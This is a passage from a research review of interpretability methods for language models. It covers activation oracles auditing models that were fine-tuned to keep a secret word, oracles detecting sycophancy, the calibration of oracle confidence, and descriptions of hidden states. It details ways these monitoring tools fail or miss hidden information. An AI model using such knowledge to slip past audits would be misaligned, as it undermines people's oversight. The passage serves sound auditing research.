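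One of their tests gives the oracle states from the same tokens in two different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. This rules out an oracle that only identifies the tokens, but not text inversion. The states also contain information from the earlier text, so an oracle that recovered that text would pass.

Some apparent failures were problems of measurement. The original oracle for Qwen3-8B was only 50 percent accurate at detecting when the model was flattering a user, because it answered "No" almost every time. But the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83. Villuri and colleagues found much the same for a model that always answered "YES". The oracle also did better with more hidden states. When asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's state and 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen3-8B scored below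 2.10 when asked the same question with the full text.

### Confidence scores

Oracles usually answer even when they are likely to be wrong. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a number that would show which answers to trust. They tested four oracles on the word game with 20 secret words, using 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. In one method, the oracle named the word freely and then rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. In another, called forced choice, the researchers computed the probability the oracle gave each of the 20 words and took the highest.

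| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | AUC, stated confidence | Accuracy, forced choice | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.52 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.40 | 53% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.50 | 59% | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.53 | 55% | 0.96 |

The stated confidence is useless, because the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 22 percent of the time. Forced choice is much better on both measures. When the oracles answered freely, nearly all their wrong answers were words like "secret" or "password" that were not among the 20. On those samples, the oracles picked the right word under forced choice a third to a half of the time.

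These results are also the clearest evidence that an oracle can convey privileged information. The oracles received hidden states only from the end of a prompt such as "Hint me", before the model had written any hint. Without the hidden states, their input would be the same for all 20 words, so they could be right at most 5 percent of the time. With forced choice, they were right 53 to 65 percent of the time. However, the models were each fine-tuned around a single word, which may leave a stronger trace than most things an auditor would want to find.

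Someone searching for an unknown goal has no list of 20 candidates, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the oracle 20 times and using the share of samples that agree as the confidence. At temperature 1, this had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.89. Bauer and colleagues used a similar filter on the word game. Their oracle was right 47 percent of the time overall, but 94 percent of the time on the items where at least eight of ten samples agreed, about a fifth of the total.

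The choice of layer can also determine whether an oracle seems to work. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6 percent with states from halfway through the model and 41 percent with states from three quarters of the way through.

### Oracles that learn to ignore a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the suspected model itself can make the oracle worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play the word game with five words and trained oracles on the hidden states of the original model and of these copies.

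For copies that gave hints and had learned only the game, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different word named it 71 percent of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same word only 35 percent. All the oracles did worse, and differed less, on copies that had learned to refuse requests for the word. When a copy had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

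A likely explanation is that the trace of "leaf" was present in all the states the oracle was trained on but was never part of a correct answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Linear probes on the oracle's own hidden states could still identify the word far more often than chance, and undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability more than undoing it elsewhere. Both results suggest that the information reached the oracle but not its answer. The probes are the weaker evidence, because each word belonged to only a few fine-tuned models, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the model rather than the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem for similar probes that they trained on the copies themselves.

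The 94 percent result should not count as evidence of privileged information. These oracles received states from the model's response, and in some tests that response was a hint, so an oracle could have recovered the hint and guessed the word from it.

The study covers one base model and five words. If the effect is general, researchers should train an oracle on a version of the model saved before the suspicious fine-tuning. That would not help with something the original model also represents all the time, because the oracle could learn to ignore that too.

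### Descriptions trained without labels

LIT and Activation Oracles both depend on questions whose answers researchers can check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of this dependence. Their method trains two copies of a model together. The first turns a hidden state h into a written description, and the second turns the description back into a vector ĥ. The closer ĥ is to h, the better the description counts. The researchers measure success as

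variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. If the hidden states have an average squared distance of 10 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, the result is 0.7.

Two untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on another model's summaries of the input text. The variance explained was then 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, so the copies were not relying on a hidden code in the wording.

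Text inversion is still a problem with reconstruction. A model computes its hidden state from the text, so an accurate account of the text is a good basis for reconstructing it, and the initial summaries push the descriptions towards giving such an account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their main tests too. The descriptions also contain many false claims about the input, and further training did not make these less common. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

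The better evidence comes from cases that the text doesn't explain. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would answer in well before it began its answer, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In one, "Russian" appeared before any plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

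They also edited descriptions and used the second copy to turn the edits into changes to the hidden state. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the hidden state at one token. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't specify which number to choose, so the model was apparently using the information about the reward that the description had captured.

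### The part of a state that the model can report

A verbalizer may also miss information because the model does not hold it in a form that it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to separate the part of a hidden state that a model can report from the rest. Their Jacobian lens modifies the logit lens:

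softmax(W · J(l) · h(i, l))

As with the logit lens, this leaves out a rescaling step. The matrix J(l) gives the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change in a layer-l state on the last layer's states at the same token and all later ones. The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) leaves the state unchanged. Each token in the vocabulary then has a direction in layer l that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that token at some point.

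They applied this to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of many concepts, they took the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector with 16 of the lens's directions, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of its variance.

To see which part of the vector mattered for reports, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped one concept for another in its hidden states, such as soccer for rugby. When they swapped only the small part that the lens's directions captured, the new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. When they swapped the remaining 93 percent of the vector, scaled to the same size, the new concept reached the top five in 5 percent. That effect disappeared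 when they prevented the concept from re-entering the lens's directions in later layers.

Some of this contrast follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the words a model writes, but the size of the gap is still informative. A Patchscope uses the model's own later layers to produce its description, so it may have access mainly to the small reportable part of a state. If so, the absence of a property from the description would be poor evidence that the state lacks it. A linear probe doesn't have this limitation, because it can use any direction that helps predict its labels.
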